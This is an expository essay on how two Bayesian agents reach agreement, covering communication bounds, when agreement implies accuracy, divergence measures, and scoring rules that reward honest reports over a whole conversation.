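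Both agents may also have to speak. If two parties only want to compute an answer, one can send all their evidence and the other can compute it. This may not produce agreement, because the sender learns nothing. Aaronson's example is f = (2x + y)/3, where Alice sees the random bit x and Bob sees the random bit y.

| x | y | Answer | Alice's first estimate | Bob's first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
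| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 2/3 |

If only Alice speaks, Bob learns the answer, but she is still 1/6 away from it in every row. If only Bob speaks, Alice learns the answer, but he is still 1/3 away. For any ε below 1/6, they need a message in each direction.

### A question that keeps the agents apart

The standard protocol can come fairly close to needing 1/ε² messages. To show this, Aaronson designed a question in which every message settles one disagreement and creates another. Alice has a list of random signs x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, each +1 or −1, and Bob has a similar list y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on. They want to estimate

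F = 1/2 + 2ε × (x₁ + x₁y₁ + y₁x₂ + x₂y₂ + y₂x₃ + …).

Every term except x₁ multiplies one of Alice's signs by one of Bob's. A term averages to zero for anyone who doesn't know all of its signs, so at first Alice can evaluate only x₁ and Bob can't evaluate anything. The table shows the conversation for ε = 0.01, x₁ = +1, y₁ = −1, x₂ = −1, y₂ = −1 and x₃ = +1.

| Message | Speaker's estimate | Sign it reveals | Terms the listener can now add | Listener's new estimate |
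|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Alice) | 0.52 | x₁ = +1 | x₁ and x₁y₁ | 0.50 |
| 2 (Bob) | 0.50 | y₁ = −1 | x₁y₁ and y₁x₂ | 0.52 |
| 3 (Alice) | 0.52 | x₂ = −1 | y₁x₂ and x₂y₂ | 0.54 |
| 4 (Bob) | 0.54 | y₂ = −1 | x₂y₂ and y₂x₃ | 0.52 |

After each message, the listener's estimate includes every term in the speaker's, plus one more that only the listener can evaluate. The two estimates stay exactly 2ε apart until no signs are left.

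If the lists are too long, F drifts outside the range from 0 to 1, so Aaronson cuts F off at 0 and 1 and keeps the lists short enough that the cutoff rarely matters. With δ = 1/2, the agents then need on the order of 1/(ε² log(1/ε)) messages.

In practice, this is still far below the ceiling. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 1/2, his formula gives each agent about 960 signs and keeps them from agreeing for about 1,900 messages, compared with a ceiling of 2 million. With ε = 0.1, it gives each agent less than one sign, so the construction does not show that agents who accept that tolerance could need anywhere near 1,000 messages.

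The question also has to be built for a particular ε. Aaronson sketched another version whose terms shrink gradually, so that agreement on a single question is slow for a wide range of tolerances. It takes about 1/ε^(2−γ) messages, for any γ between 0 and 1 chosen in advance.

He also claimed that a different protocol could settle the original question in only two messages. His *attenuated protocol* makes the messages noisier as the conversation goes on. In the standard protocol, whenever the agents stop, the last sign has just created a new gap between them. If the signs weaken gradually instead, no single one has much effect. He argued that weakening the messages by a small amount adds disagreement proportional to the square of that amount. Going from full strength to zero in k equal steps would then add about k × (1/k)² = 1/k, compared with 1 for stopping abruptly.

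To carry this out, Alice sends her first k signs but replaces some with coin tosses, doing so more often for signs further down the list. Bob does the same. Neither has to wait for the other's signs, so each can send the whole list as one message. For δ = 1/2, k is about 11, whatever the value of ε.

The published calculation, however, leaves out the signs that the noise flips. A flipped sign pushes the estimates apart, because Bob relies on the sign he received while Alice knows the real one. When these cases are included, the average squared gap never falls below 4ε², its value before any messages were sent. The two-message result should therefore count as a conjecture. In his talk a year earlier, Aaronson had conjectured the opposite, that the standard protocol was always best.

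### When to stop

The agents are guaranteed to (ε, δ)-agree at some point within 1/(δε²) messages, but they may disagree again after the next message. Aaronson accepted this weaker guarantee because, for any number of messages, there may be some perverse question on which the agents nearly agree until the last message and then disagree sharply. He thought it unfair to count such cases against them.

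If the agents stop as soon as their figures match, saying "we agree, so let's stop" is itself a message that the listener can learn from. Here is a small example with four equally likely states.

| State | Does the event happen? | Alice's cell | Alice's estimate | Bob's cell | Bob's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | Yes | {1, 3} | 1/2 | {1, 2} | 1/2 |
| 2 | No | {2} | 0 | {1, 2} | 1/2 |
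| 3 | No | {1, 3} | 1/2 | {3, 4} | 1/2 |
| 4 | Yes | {4} | 1 | {3, 4} | 1/2 |

Bob speaks first and says 1/2, which he would have said in any state. Alice's estimate is also 1/2, so she announces that they agree and can stop. In state 2 her estimate would have been 0, and she would not have said this. Bob can therefore rule out state 2, which leaves only state 1. Her announcement moves his estimate to 1 while hers stays at 1/2, so they no longer agree.

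The agents can avoid this by choosing when to stop before the conversation starts, so that stopping reveals nothing about anyone's evidence. In the talk, they set T = 1/(δε²) and stop after a randomly chosen number of messages between 1 and T.

This works because the proof limits the total disagreement in a conversation. After each message, the agents have some probability of being more than ε apart. Each message raises the mean square by at least that probability times ε², and the total rise cannot exceed 1. So although agents can move apart again after agreeing, these probabilities add up to at most 1/ε², however long the conversation lasts. For ε = 0.1, the sum is at most 100. Over 1,000 messages, the average is then at most 10%, so agents who stop at a random point have at most a 10% chance of being more than 0.1 apart.

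Another solution is to fix the exact length before the conversation starts. In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Alice and Bob use the prior and their knowledge of each other's partitions to work out which stopping time would give the smallest average squared gap. They both do the same calculation from the same information, so they get the same answer without discussing it. But they have to work through every conversation they might have, which may take far too much computation.

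The paper also measures agreement differently from Aaronson, which can easily mislead readers who compare their results. Its agents ε-agree if one quarter of the average squared gap between their estimates is at most ε. This quantity is the average squared distance from each estimate to the midpoint between the two. Because ε measures a squared distance, the limit on the number of messages is proportional to 1/ε rather than 1/ε². *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses the same measure and gives the same limit.

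The protocol is no faster than Aaronson's for the same guarantee. On the paper's scale, an ε of 0.01 allows an average squared gap of 0.04, so the agents may typically be 0.2 apart. To guarantee Aaronson's (0.1, 0.1)-agreement, the agents have to set the paper's ε to δε²/4, using Aaronson's δ and ε, which gives 0.00025. The paper allows up to 1,000/ε messages for its version of the two-bit protocol, or 4 million here, about the same as Aaronson's 3.1 million. Both papers write the threshold for "high" and "low" as ε/4, but this is a different distance in each.

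A length fixed in advance ensures that the estimates are probably close when the agents stop, but another message might still have separated them. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* defines a stricter condition for agents who report which action they think is best, not a probability. They are in *lasting agreement* on an action if it is the best choice for every agent, given any evidence that the agent might still have. Everyone would then give the same report whatever they had seen, so further reports reveal nothing and the agreed action can never change. (In the approximate version, other actions may be better by up to ε.)

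This can take much longer than reaching agreement for the first time. In an example from the paper, Alice and Bob each have a whole number and must decide whether the two numbers are equal or one apart. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 100 and each equal pair is 1.5 times as likely as each unequal pair.

Suppose both have 20. From Alice's point of view, Bob could have 19, 20 or 21, with weights of 1, 1.5 and 1. She puts the chance that the numbers are equal at 1.5/3.5, or 43%, so she says "not equal". Bob reasons the same way, and they agree at once on the wrong answer.

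Someone with 1 or 100 would have said "equal", because the other person could have only two possible numbers, and the chance of a match would be 1.5/2.5, or 60%. So the first round rules out 1 and 100. That makes 2 and 99 the new ends of the range, and the second round rules those out. Alice and Bob both say "not equal" for nineteen rounds. By the twentieth, they have ruled out 19, so both switch to "equal", and each can tell from the other's answer that this is right. If Bob had had 21, Alice would have said "equal" and Bob "not equal" in the twentieth round, before they agreed again.

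The average number of rounds grows in proportion to the range of numbers. Yet the agents could have settled the question with one bit each, by saying whether their number was odd or even.

This is consistent with Aaronson's limit. Under the prior, the agents' answers have only about a 1% chance of differing in any given round, so for almost any reasonable δ the agents agree from the beginning. Lasting agreement must hold even in rare cases, so the time needed to reach it can depend on how much evidence there is.

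## Checking whether the agreed figure is right

Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private and estimate the probability that the two results differ. Neither coin gives any information about the other, so both say 1/2 and agree at once. Each would have said 1/2 whatever their own coin had shown, so neither learns anything from the other's estimate, however many times they repeat it. If they had told each other their results instead, both would know whether the results differed.

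This is a *false consensus*, in which the agents agree on an estimate that does not reflect what they know between them. The *pooled estimate* is the one both would hold if they told each other all their evidence. A conversation achieves *information aggregation* if the agreed estimate equals or nearly equals the pooled estimate. The pooled estimate can still be far from the outcome, but it is the best that the agents' evidence allows.

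The four-state exchange passes this test. In state 1, the agents' combined evidence leaves states 1 and 2, so the pooled estimate is 1/2, the same figure they agreed on. Polemarchakis's grid of two rows and three columns fails the test when Bob speaks first, because his opening figure reduces the grid to the coin problem, with entries 1 and 0 in the first row and 0 and 1 in the second.

A false consensus can lead agents to choose a poor action. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* constructs decisions on which the agents agree from the start and never stop agreeing, so further reports cannot help them. Perfect play would earn almost 1, but the action two agents agree on earns at most 1/√N, where N measures how complex the decision is. For N = 100, that limit is 0.1. The paper also proves a minimum of roughly the same size, so two agents who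 agree on a simple decision can't do too badly.

### Substitutes and complements

Whether it is safe to rely on agreement depends on how each agent's evidence affects the value of the others'. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) illustrates this with a commuter who wants to know if it will rain. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are *substitutes*, which means that each is worth less to someone who already has the other, though both are useful. The temperature and the dew point are *complements*, so each is worth more to someone who has the other. Neither is much help alone, but rain is likely when the two are close together.

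Medical tests are a simple case of substitutes. Suppose a patient has an even chance of having a disease. Alice and Bob each run a test that is right 80% of the time, and the tests err independently. One positive result raises the probability to 0.80, and two raise it to 0.94.

| Evidence | Possible estimates | Average squared error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.250 | |
| One test | 0.20 or 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.090 |
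| Both tests | 0.06, 0.50 or 0.94 | 0.118 | 0.042 |

The second test is worth less than half as much as the first. In the example with two coins, the first coin is worth nothing and the second removes all the error. Chen and Waggoner prove that the coins are complements in every decision problem, as long as each lands heads between 25% and 75% of the time. Scoring the estimates differently would therefore not help.

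### Two definitions of substitutes

Two papers independently proved that agreement implies accuracy when the agents' evidence consists of substitutes, but they define the word differently.

Kong and Schoenebeck call pieces of evidence substitutes if they are independent *given the outcome*, and complements if they are independent before anyone knows the outcome. Alice's and Bob's tests are substitutes because, among patients who have the disease, whether one test is right doesn't affect the chance that the other is, and the same holds among patients who don't have it. The coins are complements but not substitutes, because if someone reveals that the results differ, Alice's heads means that Bob has tails.

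Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, use a condition called *rectangle substitutes*. Picture a table in which Alice's evidence picks the row and Bob's picks the column. Each message rules out some of the speaker's rows or columns, so the conversation always narrows the table to a smaller block of rows and columns, or rectangle. Within a rectangle, there are four average squared errors to compare:

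- the outside observer's, who knows only the rectangle;
- Alice's, who also knows her row;
- Bob's, who also knows his column;
- the error of someone who knows both.

The condition is that, in every rectangle,

(Bob's error − error with both) ≤ (observer's error − Alice's error).

The left side is the value of Alice's evidence to someone who already has Bob's, and the right side is its value to someone who doesn't. For the two tests, the two sides are 0.042 and 0.090, so the condition holds. For the coins, the left side is 1/4 − 0 = 1/4, and the right side is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0.

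The two sides are equal when the answer is a sum of two independent parts, one known to each agent, as in Aaronson's question (2x + y)/3 from the last section. Alice's bit reduces the squared error by 1/9 whether or not one knows Bob's bit, so the condition holds.

Checking the table as a whole isn't enough, as Frongillo and colleagues show with another example. Alice and Bob both see the same coin toss, and each also receives a private digit, 0 or 1. After heads, the digits match 90% of the time, and after tails, they differ 90% of the time. Alice and Bob estimate the probability that the digits differ. Over the whole table, Alice's evidence is worth 0.16 to someone without Bob's and only 0.09 to someone with it, mainly because either agent could supply the result of the toss. But once everyone knows that the coin landed heads, Alice's digit is worth nothing without Bob's and 0.09 with it.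 The two immediately agree on a 10% chance that the digits differ, although their digits together determine the answer.

Neither definition includes the other. The next table compares them on several cases, using squared error for the rectangle condition.

| Evidence | Independent given the outcome? | Rectangle substitutes? | Do exact estimates reach the pooled estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate 80% tests, prior 50% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
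| Two separate 80% tests, prior 90% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both agents read the same 80% test | No | Yes | Yes |
| Each has a 50% chance of holding a key, and a safe needs both | No | No | Yes |
| Two coins: do they differ? | No | No | No |

In the second row, one negative result lowers the probability only from 0.90 to 0.69, but two lower it to 0.36. Chen and Waggoner use this case to show that tests can be independent given the outcome without being substitutes under squared error. The first test reduces the error by 0.015 and the second by a further 0.019.

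In the third row, the tests share all their errors, so they are not independent given the outcome. They still easily satisfy the rectangle condition, because a second copy of a result adds no information.

The safe example meets neither definition, since a key is worth more to someone who knows the other key is available. The exchange still leads to accurate agreement because Alice says 1/2 if she has a key and 0 if she doesn't, so her figure reveals whether she has one. Each definition is sufficient for agreement to be accurate, but the example shows that neither is necessary.

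### Adding up the information that is left

Kong and Schoenebeck's proof measures uncertainty in bits. If an event has probability p, the uncertainty about it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit when p is 1/2 and zero when p is 0 or 1. The value of a piece of evidence is the average amount by which it reduces this uncertainty.

They count the agents as nearly agreeing if each agent's private evidence is worth at most ε bits to an outside observer who has heard the conversation. The proof then shows that little information can be left:

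1. Each message rules out only some of the speaker's possible evidence. If the agents' evidence was independent given the outcome at the start, it therefore still is after any conversation.
2. Learning Alice's evidence may change what Bob's is worth. The drop in its value equals the information that her evidence gives about his, minus the information it would give about his to someone who already knew the outcome. The second quantity is zero because of the independence, and the first can't be negative. So Bob's evidence never becomes more valuable.
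3. All the evidence together is worth as much as Alice's alone, plus what Bob's is worth once one has hers. By step 2, this is at most the sum of their separate values.
4. Each separate value is at most ε, so the total is at most 2ε. With n agents, it is at most nε.

For the two tests with an even prior, the first is worth 0.278 bits and the second 0.182. The drop of 0.096 bits equals the information one test result gives about the other. Step 2 fails for the coins. Alice's coin gives no information about Bob's beforehand, but it gives a full bit to someone who knows the outcome. The drop is therefore 0 − 1 = −1 bit, so Bob's coin gains a bit of value, and the pair is worth one bit even though neither coin is worth anything alone.

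The theorem covers any way of taking turns, including protocols in which the agents send only rough summaries. Agents who state exact probabilities for a yes-or-no event need only one round to reach the pooled estimate. For example, Alice's positive test turns even odds into 4 to 1. Bob can then multiply her odds by 4 for his own positive test, without knowing how she arrived at them, and get 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94.

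The limit of nε applies to an average over all possible cases, so a particular group can still be badly wrong. Suppose that four agents think an event is 99% likely, each has a separate test that is right 80% of the time, and they report probabilities to the nearest 10%. An agent's estimate becomes 99.7% after a positive test and 96% after a negative one, so all four report 100% whatever their results. If all four tests are negative, the pooled estimate is only 28%. This happens about once in 176 cases, so it adds little to the average.

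### When the agents are close only to each other

Kong and Schoenebeck compare each agent's figure with the outside observer's, but people who want to know if they agree usually compare their figures with each other. If Alice and Bob have both read the same positive result, they both start at 0.80, so they agree with each other while the observer is still at 0.50.

Closeness to the observer also makes the proof short under the rectangle condition. Frongillo and colleagues rewrite the condition in terms of distances. In every rectangle, the average squared distance from Bob's estimate to the pooled estimate is at most the average squared distance from the observer's estimate to Alice's. So if Alice's estimate is close to the observer's, Bob's must be close to the pooled estimate.

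If Alice's and Bob's estimates are close only to each other, the proof needs an extra step. Let g be the average squared gap between their estimates. Suppose we divide the range from 0 to 1 into N intervals and tell Bob which one contains Alice's estimate.

1. Choose the intervals so that none is longer than 2/N and so that the two estimates rarely fall in different ones. A boundary placed at random separates two nearby estimates only rarely, so some choice of boundaries keeps the probability of a split to at most N√g.
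2. Bob's average squared distance from the pooled estimate is the sum of two parts. One is the distance that would remain after the hint, and the other is how far the hint would move him.
3. Someone who knew only the interval would know Alice's estimate to within 2/N. By the rectangle condition, Bob's remaining squared distance after the hint is at most (2/N)², or 4/N².
4. Bob can usually guess the hint, because Alice's estimate is probably in the same interval as his own. It therefore moves him little on average, and this part is at most 2N√g.
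5. The total is at most 4/N² + 2N√g. Narrow intervals make the hint more informative but harder for Bob to guess. Setting N to g^(−1/6) balances the two and gives a total of 6g^(1/3).

The paper's ε is g/4, so the limit is 6(4ε)^(1/3), which is rounded up in the paper to 10ε^(1/3). Reversing the roles in the argument gives the same limit for Alice.

This guarantee is weak in practice. Suppose the agents want their average squared distance from the pooled estimate to be at most 0.01, a typical distance of about 0.1. The formula requires ε = 10⁻⁹, so their estimates must typically be within a hundredth of a percentage point of each other. For the two-bit protocol, the upper bound on reaching that level of agreement is a trillion messages.

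Frongillo and colleagues show that agents who know the rectangle condition holds can skip a long conversation and exchange their first estimates, rounded to the nearest 0.1, which takes four bits from each agent. By the rectangle condition, the squared distance from the pooled estimate is then at most 0.01 on average. The theorem is still useful because it applies to any conversation that ends in agreement, even if nobody designed it to be accurate.

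It also removes a problem from the last section, where agents could nearly agree and then disagree sharply after the next message. Under the rectangle condition, agents who ε-agree are already close to the pooled estimate. Further messages can't increase the agents' average squared distance from that estimate, so the agents 10ε^(1/3)-agree at every later step.

If the evidence violates the condition, the limit rises to 10ε^(1/3) + δ, where δ is the largest average violation over any way of dividing the table into rectangles. For the two coins, δ is 1/4 and ε is 0, so the limit is 1/4, which is exactly how far the agents are from the pooled estimate. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) replaces the condition with broader ones that also work without a known prior.

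### Why the error measure matters

Squared distance can make a serious disagreement about a rare event look trivial. Frongillo and colleagues give the example of two people who put the probability of a catastrophe at 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻². The squared gap is about 0.0001, the same as between 0.50 and 0.51, even though one person thinks the catastrophe is a hundred million times as likely as the other does.

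*KL divergence* distinguishes these cases. If the right probability is p and someone reports q, it equals

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Reporting 0.50 when the right figure is 0.51 gives a divergence of 0.0003 bits. Reporting 10⁻¹⁰ when the right figure is 10⁻² gives 0.25 bits, nearly 900 times as much.

Squared distance and KL divergence both belong to a family called *Bregman divergences*. To construct one, draw a smooth curve G that bends upwards between 0 and 1, and draw its tangent at the reported estimate x. The divergence from y to x is the height of the curve above that tangent at y:

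D(y‖x) = G(y) − G(x) − (y − x)G′(x).

The curve G(x) = x² gives squared distance, and G(x) = x log₂ x + (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) gives KL divergence. The error measures built from convex curves like these are exactly the ones for which an agent's best report is their expected value. Absolute distance isn't one of them, because the best report under it is the agent's median.

Frongillo and colleagues extend both parts of the theory to this family. In their version of the two-bit protocol, the speaker says "medium" when the divergence between their estimate and the observer's is below ε/2. The maximum number of messages still doesn't depend on how much the agents know, but it grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. They measure the agents' disagreement by the average divergence from each estimate to the midpoint between the two.

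Agreement again implies accuracy if the divergence satisfies a loose version of the triangle inequality, as nearly all natural choices do. For KL divergence, the limit is proportional to ε^(1/3)(log 1/ε)^(2/3), only slightly worse than for squared distance. The proof is harder because the KL curve becomes infinitely steep at 0 and 1. Estimates near these ends can be close in distance but far apart in divergence, so the proof can no longer use intervals of equal length.

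The evidence must also satisfy the rectangle condition under the chosen measure. The two tests with a 90% prior fail it under squared error. In bits, however, the first test adds 0.105 and the second adds 0.085, so they are substitutes. Chen and Waggoner prove that pieces of evidence that are independent given the outcome are always substitutes when measured in bits. A conversation preserves that independence, so Kong and Schoenebeck's condition is a special case of the rectangle condition under KL divergence.

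Kong and Schoenebeck's own proof does not extend so easily to other measures. Step 2 requires Alice's evidence to reveal as many bits about Bob's as his does about hers. Other Bregman divergences may lack this symmetry.

### What to do in practice

Agents can rarely check the rectangle condition directly. If Alice and Bob each have ten possible pieces of evidence, they would have to examine more than a million rectangles. Later work may assume the condition, as *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) does to limit the error in Alice's estimate of her own payoff after she and Bob agree.

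A more practical question is whether the evidence could interact, that is, whether Alice's evidence would point in a different direction if Bob had seen something else. A high dew point suggests rain if Bob's thermometer shows a similar temperature, but not if it shows a much higher one. The two independent tests don't interact in this way, because a positive result on one makes the disease more likely whatever the other shows.

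Each agent can also ask whether its own estimate would have changed if it had seen something different. It would have in the keys example, where the exchange succeeds despite the interaction. In the coins example the estimates would have stayed the same, so sharing them can't reveal the evidence that matters. Rounding makes this problem worse, as it did for the four agents who all said "100%", so agents with weak evidence about an unlikely possibility should report precise figures.

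If the evidence could interact, the agents should exchange it as well as their estimates. Telling each other everything may take years, as Frongillo and colleagues point out, but usually only part of the evidence needs sharing. In the example with the shared toss, both agents already know how the coin landed, so they can settle the question by sharing one digit each. Medical test results may also need sharing. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes tests that tend to give false positives together and tests that detect different subtypes of a disease. A doctor can't tell from two probabilities alone which kind of tests produced them, but may be able to if given the names of the tests and their results.

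Agents who answer many similar questions can measure how much accuracy they lose by exchanging only estimates. On a random sample of the questions, they exchange estimates until they agree, then share all their evidence and see how far their estimates move. The accuracy theorems limit the average squared movement. If this average is large, exchanging estimates alone is not enough for questions of that kind.

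This check cannot detect errors that all the agents have in common, because those errors remain in the pooled estimate after the agents share their evidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a consensus among AI agents may come from one early, confident mistake that the others repeated. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves that if agents all rely on the same misleading internal representation of a case, adding more agents can't remove the error. No statistic computed from their answers can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one either, so someone has to compare the answers with what actually happened.

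## Getting honest reports in every round

So far, Alice and Bob have always reported what they believed. As the first section noted, a false report can make the listener rule out the true state, which can spoil every later estimate.

In the four-state example, one false report is enough to ruin the exchange. The event happens in states 1 and 4, and the true state is 1. Alice opens with 1/2 and Bob replies with 1/3, both honestly. Alice should now repeat 1/2, but suppose she says 0. She would honestly have said this only in state 3, so Bob concludes that the state is 3 and announces 0 for an event that does happen. Alice can't correct his mistake by going back to 1/2. In state 3 she would have kept saying 0, so her new report rules out the only state Bob still considered possible and leaves him unable to compute an estimate.

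Misreporting an estimate out of politeness can do the same harm as misreporting it to deceive. If Alice's estimate is 0.80 but she reports 0.70 to sound modest, Bob will infer that she has weaker evidence than she does, or evidence that nobody could have.

### Paying for a single estimate

A *proper scoring rule* sets a forecaster's payment based on the forecast and the outcome, so that reporting what they believe maximizes their expected payment. If every other report has a lower expected payment, the rule is *strictly proper*.

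Some reasonable-looking payment rules reward dishonest reports. In the last section's example, two medical tests are each right 80% of the time, and the disease has a prior probability of 1/2. Alice's test is positive, so she believes the probability of disease is 0.8. A sponsor pays her 1 minus the distance between her report and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. If she reports 0.8, she earns 0.8 with probability 0.8 and 0.2 with probability 0.2, or 0.68 on average. If she reports 1, she earns 0.80 on average, so she has an incentive to exaggerate.

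The *quadratic rule* pays 1 minus the squared error instead. To see that it is strictly proper, let p be Alice's belief and q her report.

1. Her squared error is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't.
2. By her own lights, the average is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p − 2pq + q².
3. This equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Her report has no effect on the first term, and the second is zero only when q = p.

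A false report therefore lowers her expected score by the square of the difference between her report and her belief. If her belief is 0.8, reporting 0.7 lowers it by 0.01 and reporting 0.2 lowers it by 0.36.

The *logarithmic rule* pays log₂ q if the event happens and log₂(1 − q) if it doesn't. These payments are never positive, but the sponsor can add a fixed fee without changing which report is best. A false report lowers the agent's expected payment by the KL divergence from the last section, which is zero only for an honest report. An agent who believes 0.8 but reports 0.2 loses 1.2 bits on average. The penalty has no upper limit, and it is infinite if an agent reports 0 for an event that then happens.

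### Paying for improvements

Hanson's *market scoring rule* pays agents only for improving on the current estimate. If the sponsor paid the full score for every report, Bob could copy Alice's figure and collect the same payment without contributing anything. As *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) describes the rule, there is always one current estimate, and anyone may change it by agreeing to pay the score of the old estimate and receive the score of the new one, so an agent who repeats the current figure earns nothing.

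Suppose the sponsor starts the estimate at 0.50 and uses the quadratic rule. Both tests are positive, so Alice moves the estimate to 0.80 and Bob moves it to 0.94.

| Change | Payment if the patient has the disease | Payment if not |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.210 | −0.390 |
| Bob, 0.80 to 0.94 | 0.037 | −0.246 |
| Total | 0.247 | −0.636 |

The agents can lose money, as they do here if both tests were wrong, but honest agents expect to gain on average.

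The payments *telescope*, meaning that the intermediate scores cancel. If S₀ is the score of the starting estimate and S₁, S₂ and so on are the scores of the reports, the total is (S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + … + (Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁) = Sₜ − S₀. The sponsor pays only the difference between the scores of the first and last estimates, however many reports come between them. With the quadratic rule and a starting estimate of 0.50, the total can't exceed 0.25. With the logarithmic rule and a starting estimate that treats all n outcomes as equally likely, it can't exceed log₂ n bits, which is one bit for a yes-or-no question. The sponsor can multiply all payments by a constant to make them worth the agents' time.

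A sponsor has to provide this money. Chen and colleagues point to the "no trade" theorems, which state that rational people with a common prior will not bet against each other in an unsubsidized market, however different their information is. An offer to bet reveals something about the bettor's evidence, so the other person revises their estimate and declines. This is close to Aumann's theorem, with bets in place of announcements. The sponsor's subsidy gives even a lone, well-informed agent a reason to report.

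If every agent moves the estimate to what they currently believe, the sequence of market estimates is exactly a transcript of the standard protocol. Kong and Schoenebeck found that the payments then have a simple meaning under the logarithmic rule. Let W be the outcome, H the conversation so far and X the evidence that an agent's report reveals. The agent's payment is the log of the new probability of what happened, minus the log of the old one:

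log₂ (Pr(W | H, X) / Pr(W | H)).

The average of this over the possible outcomes and evidence is, by definition, the *conditional mutual information* between X and W given H, which is the last section's measure, in bits, of the value of a piece of evidence. In the medical example, Alice earns 0.278 bits on average and Bob, who goes second, earns 0.182.

The payments also limit the length of the conversation, as the mean square did earlier. Whenever some agent still has evidence worth at least ε bits to the outside observer, the agents together earn at least ε bits on average in the next round. Total payments on a yes-or-no question are at most one bit, so for ε = 0.01 at most 100 such rounds can occur.

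### When honesty pays over a whole conversation

An agent who will not speak again has no reason to lie under a market scoring rule. They must pay the score of the old estimate, which they can't change, so they do best by maximizing the score of the new one. Economists call this *myopic* honesty because it is optimal for agents who ignore what happens after their turn.

An agent who will speak again has another way to earn money. Alice might keep quiet, let Bob move the estimate without her information, and then earn money by correcting him. Or she might mislead him first, so that his estimate needs a larger correction.

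Suppose Alice speaks, then Bob, then Alice again. The estimate starts at 0.50, the payments are quadratic, and Alice's test is positive. She has three options for her first report.

- **She tells the truth.** She moves the estimate to 0.80. Bob believes her and moves it to 0.94 if his test is positive or back to 0.50 if it is negative. This is already the pooled estimate, so she has nothing to add.
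- **She stays silent.** She leaves the estimate at 0.50. Bob takes this to mean nothing, because he expects her to stay silent whatever her result. He moves to 0.80 or 0.20 on the strength of his own test. She works out his result from his figure and moves to the pooled estimate.
- **She lies.** She moves the estimate to 0.20, as if her test were negative. Bob believes her and moves to 0.50 if his test is positive or to 0.06 if it is negative. Alice knows both results, so she corrects him.

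The next table shows the average gains, calculated from what Alice knows at the start. She believes the patient has the disease with probability 0.8, so she believes Bob's test is positive with probability 0.68.

| Alice's opening | Her first gain | Bob's gain | Her second gain | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (0.80) | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Silence (0.50) | 0 | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
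| Lie (0.20) | −0.270 | 0.208 | 0.195 | −0.075 |

Honesty is the best of the three. Lying creates more for her to correct, but she loses 0.270 by lying and recovers only 0.195. If Bob knew that she always lied, he would read 0.20 as a positive test and go straight to the pooled estimate, and she would recover none of the loss. The order is the same under the logarithmic rule, with totals of 0.278, 0.182 and −0.113 bits.

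The gains in each row add up to 0.132, because the payments telescope and the conversation always ends at the pooled estimate. Alice can therefore increase her own gain only by reducing Bob's.

Chen and colleagues use this idea to find out what Alice should do in general under the logarithmic rule. They prove that if the agents' evidence is independent given the outcome, as the two tests are, Bob earns least when Alice reveals everything at once. If instead the agents' evidence is independent before anyone knows the outcome, Bob earns least when Alice reveals nothing. (Both results assume that Bob knows what strategy she is following.)

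The last section's coin example belongs to the second case. Honest estimates reveal nothing if the coins are fair, so Kong and Schoenebeck also let the agents announce how their coins landed. If Alice announces first, she earns nothing, and Bob, who now knows the answer, earns one bit. If she waits for Bob to go first, she earns the bit.

Two coins that each land heads 60% of the time illustrate the problem with ordinary estimates. The prior probability that they land differently is 0.48. Alice's honest estimate of that probability is 0.40 if her coin lands heads and 0.60 if it lands tails, so her estimate reveals how her coin landed. The gains below are measured with a quadratic scoring rule and averaged over both of her possible results.

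| Alice's opening | Her first gain | Bob's gain | Her second gain | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Silence | 0 | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Lie | −0.030 | −0.720 | 1 | 0.970 |

She earns 25 times as much by waiting as by telling the truth. If Bob believes her, she earns even more by lying. Her coin alone reveals little about the answer, so she loses almost nothing by reporting a false figure, but it makes Bob announce 0 when the answer is 1, or 1 when it is 0. She then collects the largest possible payment for correcting him.

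Bob can work all this out too, so he has no reason to believe her opening figure. Honesty from the first message is therefore not an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Chen and colleagues note that an agent who bluffs in equilibrium has to randomize, because the other agent could decode a predictable lie.

### Which questions reward waiting

Whether honesty survives a long conversation depends on how the evidence arises. Chen and colleagues give a natural example of each kind.

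In one example, a factory makes a batch of products from either good or poor materials. A product breaks in its first month with probability 1% if the materials are good and 10% if they are poor. Each buyer knows whether their own product broke. The quality of the materials is settled beforehand and affects whether each product breaks, so the buyers' evidence is independent once the quality is known. Under the logarithmic rule, the only equilibrium is then for buyers to report honestly at their first opportunity, however many turns there are.

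In the other case, voters predict who will win an election, and each knows only their own vote. Here the evidence causes the outcome instead of the other way round. If the votes are independent, honest reporting is not an equilibrium in a market with a fixed number of turns. Kong and Schoenebeck show that if agents may hide evidence but not lie about it, an equilibrium exists in which everyone reveals everything as late as possible. Chen and colleagues prove that if the market has no last turn, no equilibrium reveals all the evidence in a finite number of trades.

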